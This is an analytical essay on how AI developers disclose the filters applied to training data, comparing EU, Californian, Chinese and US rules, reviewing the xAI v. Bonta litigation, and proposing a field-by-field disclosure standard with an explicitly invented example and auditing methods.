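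Neither annex is limited to illegal content. Under Article 53, the documents for downstream providers must also give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. If a developer knows that its pornography filter removed most clinic pages and that its model answers questions about infections badly as a result, it would struggle to meet that standard by writing "we filter our data". This requirement is probably the chatbot company's best legal basis for asking about the filter, although it appears untested.

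The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) combines the requirements of both annexes in one form. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the annexes are mandatory. According to the Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, developers should give downstream providers the information meant for them without waiting for a request. Regulators receive their part only when the AI Office requests it and states the legal basis and purpose of the request.

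The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* criticises the open text boxes in the code's documentation form because they invite sparse answers, and proposes specific criteria for subjects such as data curation. The concern is reasonable because a developer that already has a standard sentence about filtering can paste it into the box.

These documents also reach fewer people than the public summary. A school that uses a finished chatbot isn't a downstream provider, and neither is a researcher who studies the model. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to produce the documents unless the model is advanced enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk.

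### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, applies to models released since 2022. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets covering twelve topics. The ninth is whether the developer did "any cleaning, processing, or other modification" and, if so, what that work was intended to achieve in relation to the AI system.

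This provision is broader than the EU's section on illegal content because it covers every kind of filter. It also requires developers to give a reason, which is the closest either law comes to requiring them to disclose value choices. "We removed sexual content so that schools could use the model" would meet this requirement and help the chatbot company, but "we processed the data to improve quality and safety" would probably meet it too. The law doesn't expressly require developers to say what they removed, how, or how much. They must disclose the number of data points, but this covers only those included in the datasets and can be given in general ranges.

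### xAI's challenge

xAI, now called SpacexAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against the company while the case continued. As IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains, the claims rest on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. xAI argued that the law compels it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow. In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction.

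The speech claim depends largely on how strictly a court reviews the law. American courts generally apply strict scrutiny when a state forces someone to convey a particular message. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Laws regulating commercial speech usually face the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

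The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees unless they won, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to add that losing clients might still owe court costs. The test covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, as long as they aren't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a legal blog post, quotes Bernal's reasoning at length. He held that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information they need to choose between models. xAI had argued that California was trying to influence its models' opinions by targeting their data. Bernal found nothing in the law's wording to support this. He also saw nothing political in a customer wanting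 to know whether a model's training included certain medical data, which is almost exactly what the chatbot company wants to know.

Although Bernal was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, he applied the *Central Hudson* test, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but hadn't shown that it was likely to. He added that evidence later in the case might show that high-level summaries are of limited use to consumers. If developers can comply with summaries too vague to inform customers, California could therefore find it harder to prove that the law directly advances its interest in informing them.

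xAI argued that the law is vague because it doesn't define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of topics isn't exhaustive. Bernal replied that xAI had used "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint, and that the list made "high-level summary" clear enough. A developer can evidently understand what AB 2013 requires and still reveal very little about its filters.

The takings claim failed at this stage because xAI hadn't identified its trade secrets specifically enough, according to PPC Land. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The ruling doesn't settle whether a law requiring a developer to publish its whole word list, for example, would take its property.

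xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In its reply, California called the disclosures "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's own brief, which argues for a relaxed standard of review. Harrow and Rashkovich (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology*, compare AB 2013 to an ingredient label and urge the court to apply *Zauderer*. They rely partly on *Stolfi*, a 2025 case about reports that Oregon requires from drug manufacturers. The Ninth Circuit recognised there that a compelled report can be commercial speech even if it doesn't propose a sale.

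An ingredient label is a good comparison for most of the law, such as the topics on where data came from. It fits data cleaning less well, because a label lists what is in the food, not what the manufacturer removed or why. Reasons for removing data are also more likely to be controversial than a list of sources.

xAI put its case to the Ninth Circuit on 18 November 2026. The court hadn't published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

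### Forced definitions

A law that made developers define what they remove would be harder to defend than AB 2013. California tried something similar with social media. AB 587, passed in 2022, required large platforms to report twice a year whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. The state later added the distribution of illegal drugs to the list. Platforms also had to report how many posts they flagged in each category and what they did about them.

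X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, challenged the law and won an injunction against these requirements on appeal. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the reports probably weren't commercial speech. It reasoned that a platform takes a position in a political dispute when it says whether it treats a post about election fraud as misinformation, and that writing this position into a policy doesn't make it commercial. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California didn't argue that the law could survive it.

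California had defended AB 587 as a transparency measure that would help people choose a platform. Smith answered that some customers might also choose a platform by its managers' political affiliations, but that a law forcing the company to reveal them wouldn't be regulating commercial speech.

A law on filtering could run into the same problem, since developers also filter for hate speech and extremism, and their definitions can be just as political. Two differences might help it, though neither is certain to persuade a court. First, AB 587 named the categories and, in the court's view, made companies recast their practices in the state's language, whereas a filtering law could let developers describe the categories they actually used. But platforms that hadn't defined a category could say so under AB 587, and the court still found that the law compelled them to reveal a view. Second, a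 filter changes a product that other firms build on, so a description of it looks more like ordinary product information, but moderation also changes the product that a platform's users get.

The court suggested two less intrusive alternatives, without deciding whether either would be constitutional. A platform could disclose whether it moderates certain categories without defining them, or it could publish a sample of removed posts without explaining why it removed them. Both ideas would work for filters. A developer could say that it filtered sexual content and publish 200 removed pages chosen at random. If 2% of the removed pages came from clinics, the sample would contain about four of them, and the chatbot company might learn more from those pages than from a definition.

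Requiring numbers may be no safer from legal challenge than requiring definitions, even though numbers are closer to plain fact. In *X Corp.*, the court's injunction also covered the statistics, which depended on the categories the state had named. Error rates also depend on definitions, so a law that required them without definitions would produce figures that customers couldn't interpret.

A court can uphold part of a disclosure law and block the rest. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked mandatory reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. Indirect emissions are quantities too, so the court did not simply separate facts from opinions. Lawmakers who want developers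 to report several facts about their filters would be wise to write each requirement so that it still works if a court blocks the others.

### China, federal purchasing and voluntary standards

China's GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended national standard for generative AI services, regulates filtering itself more closely than the EU or California does. It lists the risks that developers must guard against, from violations of "core socialist values" to discrimination, and specifies filtering with keywords, classifiers and manual checks. The 2024 technical document that preceded it required developers to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, of which at least 96% had to be acceptable. This check measures how much unacceptable material remains but not how much acceptable material was removed, so a developer could delete every page that mentions politics and still pass. The results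 go into a security assessment for the authorities rather than a document for customers, but customers can read the risk categories in the published standard.

The US government has some influence as a buyer. Under an executive order of July 2025, federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget in December 2025 directs agencies to obtain certain documents, including a model, system or data card, and allows them to request more about how the developer trained the model. A filter that removed one side of a political argument could well involve an ideological judgment. But a typical model card has only a sentence or two on filtering, so an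 agency would have to ask the developer directly about such a filter.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, has drafted a standard for documenting datasets and models, meant as a starting point for standards bodies. The standard would be voluntary, so its effect on filtering disclosures would depend largely on whether buyers insisted on it.

The Open Source AI Definition, published by the Open Source Initiative in 2024, is the most demanding of these standards on method. To call a model open source under the definition, a developer must explain how it selected, processed and filtered its data, and release the code it used. The information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. With the code, an engineer at the chatbot company could run the filter on a few hundred clinic pages and count how many it kept.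 A charity without an engineer couldn't easily do this, and the definition doesn't require the developer to do it for them. Releasing a finished model for download isn't enough to earn the open source label, and developers that don't want the label can ignore the definition.

The table shows what each rule expressly requires a developer to report about its filters to the public, regulators or customers. None requires a developer to report the rate of false removals or a measurement of how filtering changed the finished model.

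| Rule | Category | Method | Amount removed | Errors | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Illegal content only | General description | No | No | No |
| January 2025 outline of the summary (not adopted) | Yes, as the developer defined it | List of measures | No | No | No |
| AI Act documents for regulators | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI Act documents for downstream providers | No | Yes, in general terms | No | No | Only as part of the model's limitations |
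| California's AB 2013 | No, only the purpose of cleaning | No, only whether the developer cleaned the data | No | No | No |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Set by the standard | Yes, to the authorities | No | Misses only | No |
| US federal purchasing guidance | No | Only what the model, system or data card contains | No | No | No |
| Open Source AI Definition | Only through the method and code | Yes, with code | No | No | No |

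## A proposed standard, field by field

The standard proposed below is meant to fill the gaps that existing laws and standards leave. It is new, so no regulator has adopted it and no developer has tried it.

A developer would complete one entry for each filter that removes material because of its subject or tone, such as a pornography filter. Spam filters and deduplication would need an entry only if they had an unusual effect on some subject, such as tenancy agreements. Each entry has ten fields. Five apply to every filter because they take little work to complete and most users need them. The other five apply if the filter removes lawful material that a foreseeable group of users may need, or if the developer makes a claim that depends on the information. A developer that only compares images with a catalogue of known abuse files could complete only the first five fields.

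| Field | When it applies | What it looks like as boilerplate |
|---|---|---|
| Category, with borderline examples | Always | "Harmful and inappropriate content" |
| Stage of training | Always | "Throughout development" |
| Method and version | Always | "Industry-leading classifiers" |
| Known gaps | Always | "No filter is perfect" |
| Changes since the last model | Always | "We continually improve our filters" |
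| Threshold and the reason for it | When material | "Tuned to balance safety and usefulness" |
| Share removed, by source and language | When material | "A small fraction of the data" |
| Error rates on a described sample | When material | "Over 99% accurate" |
| Groups and topics most affected | When material | "Tested for fairness across diverse groups" |
| Measured effect on the model | When material | "No loss of performance on standard benchmarks" |

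Developers would have to write "not measured", or "not material" with a reason, instead of leaving a field blank. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend something similar for the EU's form, where an empty box could mean that a question doesn't apply or that the developer didn't answer it. Explicit answers also matter because many people judge silence too generously, as the laboratory games showed.

### Fields for every filter

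For the category, a developer would write a definition, list any exceptions and give at least five borderline examples with its decision on each, so that users can tell whether the filter affects their area of work. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the Swiss models, shows why a precise definition is useful. The models' developers trained their classifiers mainly on labelled texts from Arnett and colleagues and counted any text with a score above 0 as toxic. Text that merely implies bias scores above 0, so readers can tell that the category is much broader than open hatred.

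Easy examples, such as a pornographic site and a cookery page, would defeat the purpose of this field, so developers should draw the examples at random from items that scored close to the threshold. When a quality filter needs an entry, that entry should include a definition too. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a case study of filters for captioned images, recommends that developers justify what they count as "quality" data.

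The stage field covers when the developer used the filter and which data it skipped, which helps users choose a remedy. Google's report on Gemma, quoted in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, at least specifies that Google filtered "the pre-training dataset", but even "pre-training" can be too broad. For one of their models, O'Brien and colleagues used only a keyword list for most of pre-training, then added a classifier for the final part, on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The share of documents removed fell from 8.42% to 4.96%. Exemptions matter too. *Apertus* explains that its developers didn't apply the toxicity filter to code, mathematics or two sets of educational web pages.

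For the method, a developer would name the list or classifier, give its version or date, and state whether it removes pages, sentences or single words. If people labelled the training examples, the developer would also describe who they were. Arnett and colleagues complain that developers have often used proprietary classifiers that outsiders can't inspect. They mention Gopher, a DeepMind language model whose developers used Google SafeSearch, which mainly filters pornography. Without the tool's name, a reader told that Gopher's data had passed through a safety classifier might wrongly expect the classifier to have removed racist abuse.

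Known gaps are weaknesses that the developer has found or has good reason to suspect. The developer should name the subject, language or kind of user that each gap affects, so that this field doesn't become a general disclaimer. *Apertus* reports that its developers built toxicity classifiers for nine languages, whereas the training data covers 1,811. A school that teaches in Swahili, which isn't one of the nine, can see that it needs its own checks.

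The last of the five fields describes what has changed since the developer's previous model, or states that nothing has. Users need this to decide whether to repeat their tests. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that developers rarely update a model's documentation after a major update to the model, and that they number versions of the documents haphazardly or not at all. The developer should make the comparison itself, since even professional investors missed changes between one annual report and the next.

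### Fields for material facts

A threshold is hard to interpret without the reason for choosing it. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier flagged a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. That threshold is very low, but it applied only to documents that the keyword list had already flagged, and the team preferred removing too much to missing dangerous text. Rathi and Radford instead chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, a common measure that combines the share of removals that were correct with the share of the category that the filter caught. This is also a value choice, because F1 gives the two shares equal weight.

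The developers of the Apertus models set a removal rate instead of a score threshold, removing the 5% of documents in each language that their classifiers rated most toxic. If only 2% of the documents in a language were toxic, at least three-fifths of the removals in that language would be false positives. In other cases, the threshold hardly matters. *Dolma* (2024) reports that most comments in a test of its toxicity classifier scored close to 0 or 1, so any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 would have had similar results. A developer with similar results could say so in one sentence.

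The share of documents a filter removes shows how far it reaches into ordinary writing, provided the developer reports it separately from the removal of spam and duplicates. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) gives the percentage of documents removed in each language and, for five languages, by each filter. Native speakers helped set the cut-offs. A small developer can report similar figures for a sample. *From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model for phones built at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany. The team lacked the resources to count removals across the whole archive, so it published the figures for one snapshot. Its address blocklist removed 1.1% of the pages that reached it, and its profanity filter removed 0.9% of the rest.

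Developers should describe the sample they used to measure error rates, because the same filter can score very differently on different texts. When O'Brien and colleagues tested their keyword list on a set built from scientific papers, 58% of the documents it flagged belonged to the category. When they added ordinary web pages, the figure fell to 44%. The list caught 98% of the category both times. Developers should also avoid testing a filter against labels from the classifier that labeled its training data. *DETER* acknowledges that its test sets may share blind spots with its training data for this reason.

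The field also needs room for cases that reviewers can't decide. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), one researcher checked how Perspective treats mentions of minority groups by reading 50 texts it had flagged as toxic. The researcher judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and 34% unclear. Counting the unclear texts as harmless would raise the apparent rate of mistakes from 32% to 66%.

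Under groups and topics, a developer would list the worst results it found instead of an average. In the same study, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the computer-generated texts that Perspective flagged, but in only 0.7% of all the texts. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 filters on web pages and found that 13 were more likely to remove pages in African American English than pages in mainstream white American English. These included quality and language filters as well as toxicity filters, so a developer that tested only its toxicity filter for bias could miss much of the problem.

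To report the measured effect, a developer would compare models trained with and without the filter, and give their size, the test used and when in training it ran the test. *No Safe Dose* (2026) shows why the timing matters. Image generators trained on data with less unsafe material produced fewer unsafe images, although even those trained on data with no unsafe images produced some, apparently by combining safe elements. Further training on only safe images then made every version produce more unsafe images. A test run before post-training may therefore underestimate how much unsafe output the released model produces.

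### A completed entry

The entry below is for an imaginary pornography filter, and all its figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Category | Text written mainly to arouse readers sexually. We keep health advice, education, news and court records. Borderline cases: we kept a guide to using condoms and a memoir describing a rape, and removed an erotic story from a literary magazine. (Two more examples follow.) |
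| Stage | Pre-training, web pages only. We did not filter licensed books or post-training data. |
| Method and version | Our own classifier, version 3.2 (June 2026), which removes whole pages. Sixty annotators in Ireland and Kenya labelled its training examples. |
| Known gaps | The classifier misses much recent slang. Few pages about safer sex between men remain in the data. |
| Changes | The previous model's filter was a word list, which wrongly removed 3% of pages outside the category. |
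| Threshold | 0.7. We accepted more false removals in order to catch about 90% of the category. |
| Share removed | 1.4% of 1 billion pages: 1.6% in English and 1.2% in other languages; 4% of forum pages and 1.2% of other pages. |
| Error rates | The filter catches about 90% of the category and wrongly removes about 1% of other pages. Reviewers checked 5,000 removed and 10,000 kept pages, chosen at random. |
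| Groups and topics | It wrongly removes 12% of pages giving sexual-health advice and 5% of pages in Caribbean English. |
| Measured effect | In a pair of small models, the filter lowered the score on sexual-health questions from 64% to 61%. We did not repeat the test after post-training. |

Most of what this filter removes is harmless, even though its error rates look good. Suppose that 0.5% of the billion pages, or 5 million, are pornographic. The filter catches 90% of them (4.5 million) and misses 500,000. It also wrongly removes 1% of the other 995 million pages, which is 9.95 million. Only 31% of the 14.45 million pages it removes are pornographic, because harmless pages are 199 times as common as pornographic ones.

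A developer could hide this result without stating anything false. The filter makes the right decision on 98.96% of pages, so "about 99% accurate" would be true, but a filter that removed nothing would be right on 99.5%. The developer could also test the filter on a set in which half the pages are pornographic, and report that 98.9% of the pages it removed belonged to the category. Such sets are useful for building a classifier, and *Apertus* describes using them for validation, but they are a poor guide to what the filter will remove from the web. The proposed standard would therefore not accept a bare accuracy figure, and would require developers to estimate how common the category is in the real data.

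The average also doesn't show the effect on Caribbean English. Suppose that 10 million of the pages are in this dialect and that pornography is as common among them as elsewhere. The filter wrongly removes 5% of the 9.95 million harmless pages, or 497,500. It also removes 45,000 pornographic pages, so only 8% of its removals in the dialect are correct. The false removal rate for all other pages is 0.96%, and including the dialect raises the overall rate only to 1%, which is too small a change to reveal that the rate for the dialect is about five times as high.

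### A vague sentence rewritten

Most readers will not study ten fields, so the entry should begin with a short statement for the model card. The example below uses the same invented figures.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| "We filter our training data to remove sexual and other harmful content." | "Before pre-training, we removed web pages that our classifier judged to be written mainly to arouse readers. It also removed about 12% of pages giving sexual-health advice, so test the model carefully before using it for that purpose." |

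The new version is only about 25 words longer. It leaves out the threshold, the version number and the overall error rate because the company building the sexual-health chatbot needs the 12% figure far more. It also drops "other harmful content", which would need its own entries. A developer selling mainly to schools might instead start with the 500,000 pornographic pages the filter missed.

### Other designs

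Datasheets are the best-known alternative. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, ask whether a dataset's makers did any cleaning, such as removing items, and request a description if so. "We removed unsafe pages" would answer that. More usefully, a later question covers whether the cleaning could affect future uses, for example by leading to unfair treatment of some group. Gebru and colleagues reworded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, but they don't intend them to be prescriptive. They mainly want dataset makers to reflect carefully, which rigid fields may not encourage. However, without fixed requirements, a developer can answer briefly and still have a datasheet. Longpre, Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet*, describe existing data documentation as "often terse, performative" and recommend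 standardised requirements.

Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2024), in *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, offer principles instead of questions. Documentation should be comparable, legible, actionable and robust, so that people can compare it with other documents, understand it, act on it and rely on it to stay up to date. They acknowledge that these aims can conflict. A common format makes comparison easier but leaves less room for details that matter for a particular model, and a complete document may be too long for anyone to use. The framework would help someone design a filtering standard, but a developer could endorse all four principles without defining "harmful".

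The proposed standard settles some of those conflicts. It prioritizes comparison in the category, stage and method fields, and lets developers choose which groups and topics to examine. It opens with a short statement, following Chmielinski and colleagues' suggestion to give some readers "at a glance" information and others more detail.

A short label, like the energy rating on a fridge, would be easier to compare than any of these, but a single grade would require someone to decide how many lost clinic pages are as bad as one missed pornographic page. The school and the chatbot company would reasonably give different answers, so for most filters the grade would hide a value choice. A label could work for simple facts, such as whether the developer checked for known abuse images.

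In a free narrative, a developer could explain an unusual filter fully, including the arguments it had about borderline cases, and readers might learn more than they would from a table. But the developer could also leave out whatever it liked, and customers would struggle to compare two such accounts. The proposal leaves room for narrative in the reason for the threshold and the borderline examples.

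The closest official project is the draft standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) specified fields that had broad agreement but deferred much of the guidance on completing them. Without that guidance, fields are easy to fill with boilerplate. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, asked NIST for clearer guidance on implementation and data governance, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST later released a fuller draft with templates for public documents and took comments until 16 September 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). The filtering fields could fit into such a template as an extra page.

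### The cost to small developers

Gebru and colleagues accept that datasheets take time, and the proposed entry would take more. The largest extra cost is probably checking pages by hand. At one minute a page and $30 an hour, reviewing the 15,000 pages in the invented entry would cost $7,500. Gold and colleagues had a budget of 55,000 hours on high-end chips. If an hour cost $3, that would be $165,000, so the review would add about 5% for a single filter, which is affordable but not trivial.

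Comparing two models costs more. One training run by O'Brien and colleagues took about 15,600 chip-hours, or $47,000 at the same assumed price, and a comparison would require a second run. A small developer could reasonably compare much smaller models or write "not measured".

Any developer should be able to fill in the first five fields. Gold and colleagues, who built a model with 2.7 billion parameters, already name their blocklist and word list. They also explain that they remove a page only if more than one word in 200 is on the word list, so that an isolated swear word doesn't get it removed. Developers that train on a ready-made dataset could reuse the entry its makers wrote, if they didn't filter the data again.

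Longpre and colleagues write mainly for small and medium-sized developers and expect more rigorous practice from companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta. The same distinction makes sense here. Large developers should have to measure error rates whenever they are material, but small ones could measure them on a sample from one source.

### False precision

A table of percentages can make rough estimates look precise. In the invented entry, reviewers checked 10,000 of the pages the filter kept. Only about one kept page in 2,000 is pornographic, so they would expect to find about five. If they found exactly five, the true number of missed pages could plausibly be anywhere from 160,000 to 1.15 million. The filter might then catch anywhere from 80% to 97% of the category, so reporting only "90%" would greatly overstate the developer's certainty. Checking more of the pages that scored just below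 the threshold would help narrow that range, because most misses are probably there.

A larger sample won't settle the error rate when reviewers disagree about what belongs in the category. In the small check of Perspective, a third of the removed pages were unclear. In such cases, developers should give a range, round their figures and report the unclear cases separately. Even a range as wide as 80% to 97% is far more informative than "we filter for safety".

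### Contested group labels

To report errors by dialect, a developer must first identify which pages are in the dialect, and software does this badly. *Data Caricatures* asked people with experience of African American English to check pages from C4 that a program had labelled as that dialect. The reviewers found features of the dialect in only 23% of the pages the program was most confident about. Many of the wrongly labelled pages were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

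Errors in dialect labels can hide a real difference in how often a filter wrongly removes pages. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 5% of pages in a dialect and 1% of other pages, but only 23% of the pages labelled as the dialect are actually in it. The measured rate for the dialect would be about 1.9% (0.23 × 5 + 0.77 × 1), and a developer might conclude that the problem was small.

People also disagree about groups. The reviewers for *Data Caricatures* agreed no more often than chance on whether a text stereotyped speakers of the dialect. Stranisci and Hardmeier use labels such as "post-colonial", which cover people who may not see themselves as one group. Gebru and colleagues point out that privacy can prevent dataset makers from obtaining demographic information at all.

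These are good reasons not to require a fixed list of groups. A developer should choose the groups its filter is most likely to affect, name the tool used to identify them, and have speakers or members check a sample. Topics are usually easier to label, since reviewers can agree more easily on whether a page is about contraception than on who wrote it. If the labels are too poor to use, the developer should report "not measured" rather than a figure, such as 1.9%, that may falsely reassure readers.

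### Filtering less or measuring less

The standard could encourage developers to drop filters, because a developer without a pornography filter, for example, would have no entry to write and no errors to disclose. Dropping a filter would sometimes be an improvement, as with a word list that removed most clinic pages, but if the filter was a good one, a school using the model would lose protection. The standard should therefore also require developers to state whether they filtered for each of a few common categories, such as sexual content, hate speech, weapons information and known abuse images. The lack of a filter would then be as visible as a poor error rate. Developers also have other reasons to keep filtering, including the law and the quality of their models.

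The incentive to measure less is harder to remove. A developer that looks for errors may have to publish embarrassing ones, while a developer that doesn't look can write "not measured". The proposal allows that answer because banning it would encourage guesses. But assessors such as the AI Accountability Lab could count it as incomplete when the information is material, and large customers could refuse it. Regulators could also treat a developer that finds and reports a serious error more leniently than one that never checked.

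A developer can also test only the dialects on which it expects to do well. Random samples and the rule about reporting the worst results limit this, though neither stops a developer that is willing to lie. Some developers may say as little as possible, as some senders did in the laboratory when a rule required precise messages. Customers could still see which of the ten fields a developer had declined to complete, which they can't do with a sentence about "quality and safety".

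## What may be withheld and who could check it

A developer might withhold some details of its filters because they are trade secrets, because they could help someone build a weapon, or because spammers and propagandists could use them to get past the filter. These are legitimate reasons for leaving parts of an entry blank, but they don't justify withholding a general definition of the category of material removed, the stage of training at which the filter was applied, or the filter's effect on lawful subjects.

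### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors don't have it. Companies cite trade secrecy as a reason for refusing auditors access to their models, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). A filter's word list, trained classifier and labelled examples could all qualify, since a competitor could copy them and save a lot of work. An exact breakdown of removals by source might qualify too, because it could reveal which sources the developer relies on.

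Competition is a much weaker reason to withhold the categories of content a developer filters. A competitor that reads "we remove erotic fiction but keep health advice" still has to build a classifier that can tell them apart. Disclosing known gaps and error rates may cost a developer sales, but it gives competitors very little to copy. If a developer fears that exact error rates would reveal which methods work best, it could publish ranges instead. It should also specify the secret it wants to protect, which xAI failed to do when it challenged California's disclosure law.

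### Weapons information

A list of every page that a weapons filter removed would be a reading list for anyone trying to make a biological weapon, since most of the pages would still be online. A keyword list could also give them search terms if it contained rare technical words, though ordinary words like "pathogen" wouldn't help. The classifier may be the most dangerous of the three, because someone could run it on a public archive to find the most hazardous pages.

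The developer can still define the category in general terms, such as "laboratory instructions for making dangerous viruses, but not vaccine research or news about outbreaks". It can choose its borderline examples from the pages it kept. It can also publish the filter's measured effect, as Anthropic's researchers and O'Brien and colleagues did.

If the developer knows that the filter missed harmful material, it should report this only in confidence, because the details would show a misuser what the model may still know. It should publicly report what the filter removed by mistake, because that information would help a vaccine company see what the model is bad at and is of no use to a misuser.

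Security isn't a good reason to keep most other filters secret, because publishing a list of swear words or adult sites endangers nobody. The main exception is the list of hashes of known abuse images, which offenders could use to learn which of their files investigators have already identified.

### Evasion

A spammer who knows a filter's word list can avoid those words, and one who has a copy of the classifier can reword a page until its score falls below the threshold. Propagandists have a similar incentive to evade filters. This risk is a good reason to withhold word lists, classifiers, thresholds and some blocklists.

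The risk that people will evade a filter doesn't justify withholding the category of content it excludes, because a propagandist who knows that a developer excludes state media gains little without knowing how the filter recognises it. The risk also doesn't justify withholding the stage of training, the annotators' backgrounds or the share of clinic pages that the filter removed.

The risk of evasion also depends on the filter. Most operators of pornographic sites don't particularly want their pages in training data, so they are unlikely to disguise them. Nobody can evade a filter that a developer has already run on a finished dataset. Developers often reuse filters, which is a reason to keep a word list secret while it is in use, but they could publish the list once they replace it.

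### Three levels of disclosure

A developer could publish the facts most users need, give customers more detail under a confidentiality agreement, and keep full records for a regulator or auditor. The table applies these three levels of access to the ten fields of the proposed standard.

| Fields | Everyone | Customers, in confidence | Regulator or auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Definition, exceptions and borderline examples | More examples from the customer's field | Labelling guide; samples of removed and kept pages |
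| Stage and changes | Full answer | Help with deciding which tests to repeat | Dated logs of each filtering run |
| Method | Type of filter, its version and what unit it removes | Which kinds of terms or sites it targets | Word lists, classifier and code |
| Threshold and share removed | Reason for the threshold; rounded share | Shares by source and language | Exact threshold and counts |
| Errors, gaps, groups affected and effect on the model | Ranges, and any serious weakness on lawful subjects | Results for the customer's subject | All test results and reviewers' labels |

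The developer should name each item it withholds, give the reason and state who has seen it. For example, it should write "We withhold our list of 412 spam terms because spammers would avoid them, but our auditor has a copy" rather than "Some details are confidential." If a public statement would mislead readers who don't know a withheld fact, the developer should either publish the fact or drop the statement.

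Customers who download an open model often sign no contract, so its developer should publish most of the middle column. Developers need to trust whoever reads the last column. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to manage training data, suggests using outside verifiers with a legal duty of secrecy. Financial auditors already work under similar duties.

### Sampling removed and kept pages

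Readers have to take even a complete entry on trust until someone checks it. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025) found no standard tools for auditing filters and no rules requiring outside audits. The paper is about pirated material, but safety filters lack the same tools and rules.

The simplest check is to draw random pages from the removed and kept data and compare them with the developer's definition. This can show how often the filter is wrong and whether the developer applied the definition it published. Dodge and colleagues, among others, have already done this by hand.

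Random samples can easily miss a rare subject, though. If 300 removed pages include no sexual-health advice, an auditor can be about 95% confident that such pages make up less than 1% of removals. But the invented filter in the completed entry removed over 14 million pages, and 1% of those is about 145,000, which could be most of the sexual-health advice in the unfiltered data. The auditor should instead sample by subject, for example by taking 400 sexual-health pages from the unfiltered data and counting how many the filter removed. If it removed 48, the true removal rate for such pages is probably between 9% and 15%.

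The auditor also needs the removed pages, so developers would have to keep at least a random sample of them, except for illegal images. A dishonest developer could alter the sample before sharing it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a safeguard for data used in training. The developer saves records as it trains, and the inspector, who sees only hashes, chooses which records to test. Developers could hash their removed pages in the same way.

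### Rerunning the filter

An auditor with a copy of the filter can run it on a public crawl and count what it removes. Rerunning selection rules at this scale is practical. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) took a public corpus of 630 million rows, removed text that overlapped with its test questions, reapplied each of its selection rules to the rest, and trained new models on the results. These rules weren't safety filters, but the procedure would be much the same.

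Rerunning a filter shows how it treats public pages, including any that a customer cares about. It doesn't show whether the developer used this version in training and applied it to all the data, or what the filter did to licensed books that the auditor can't see. Publishing a hash of the filter's code before training would let the auditor check that the code hasn't changed since. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) goes further and ties the data sources, the eligibility rules and hashes of the data-preparation code to a fixed record of the dataset.

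An auditor may not need to see inside the classifier. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers and simulated auditors who tried to estimate how differently each one treated two groups. The number of queries an auditor could make and the computing power available mattered more than access to the classifier's inner workings. This suggests that a developer could keep its classifier secret and still let an auditor measure its errors by dialect by running many pages through it. In another test, however, the simulated developer sometimes passed off the response to one input as the response to another, and access to the inner workings was then decisive. The arrangement therefore works best when the auditor has no reason to suspect cheating.

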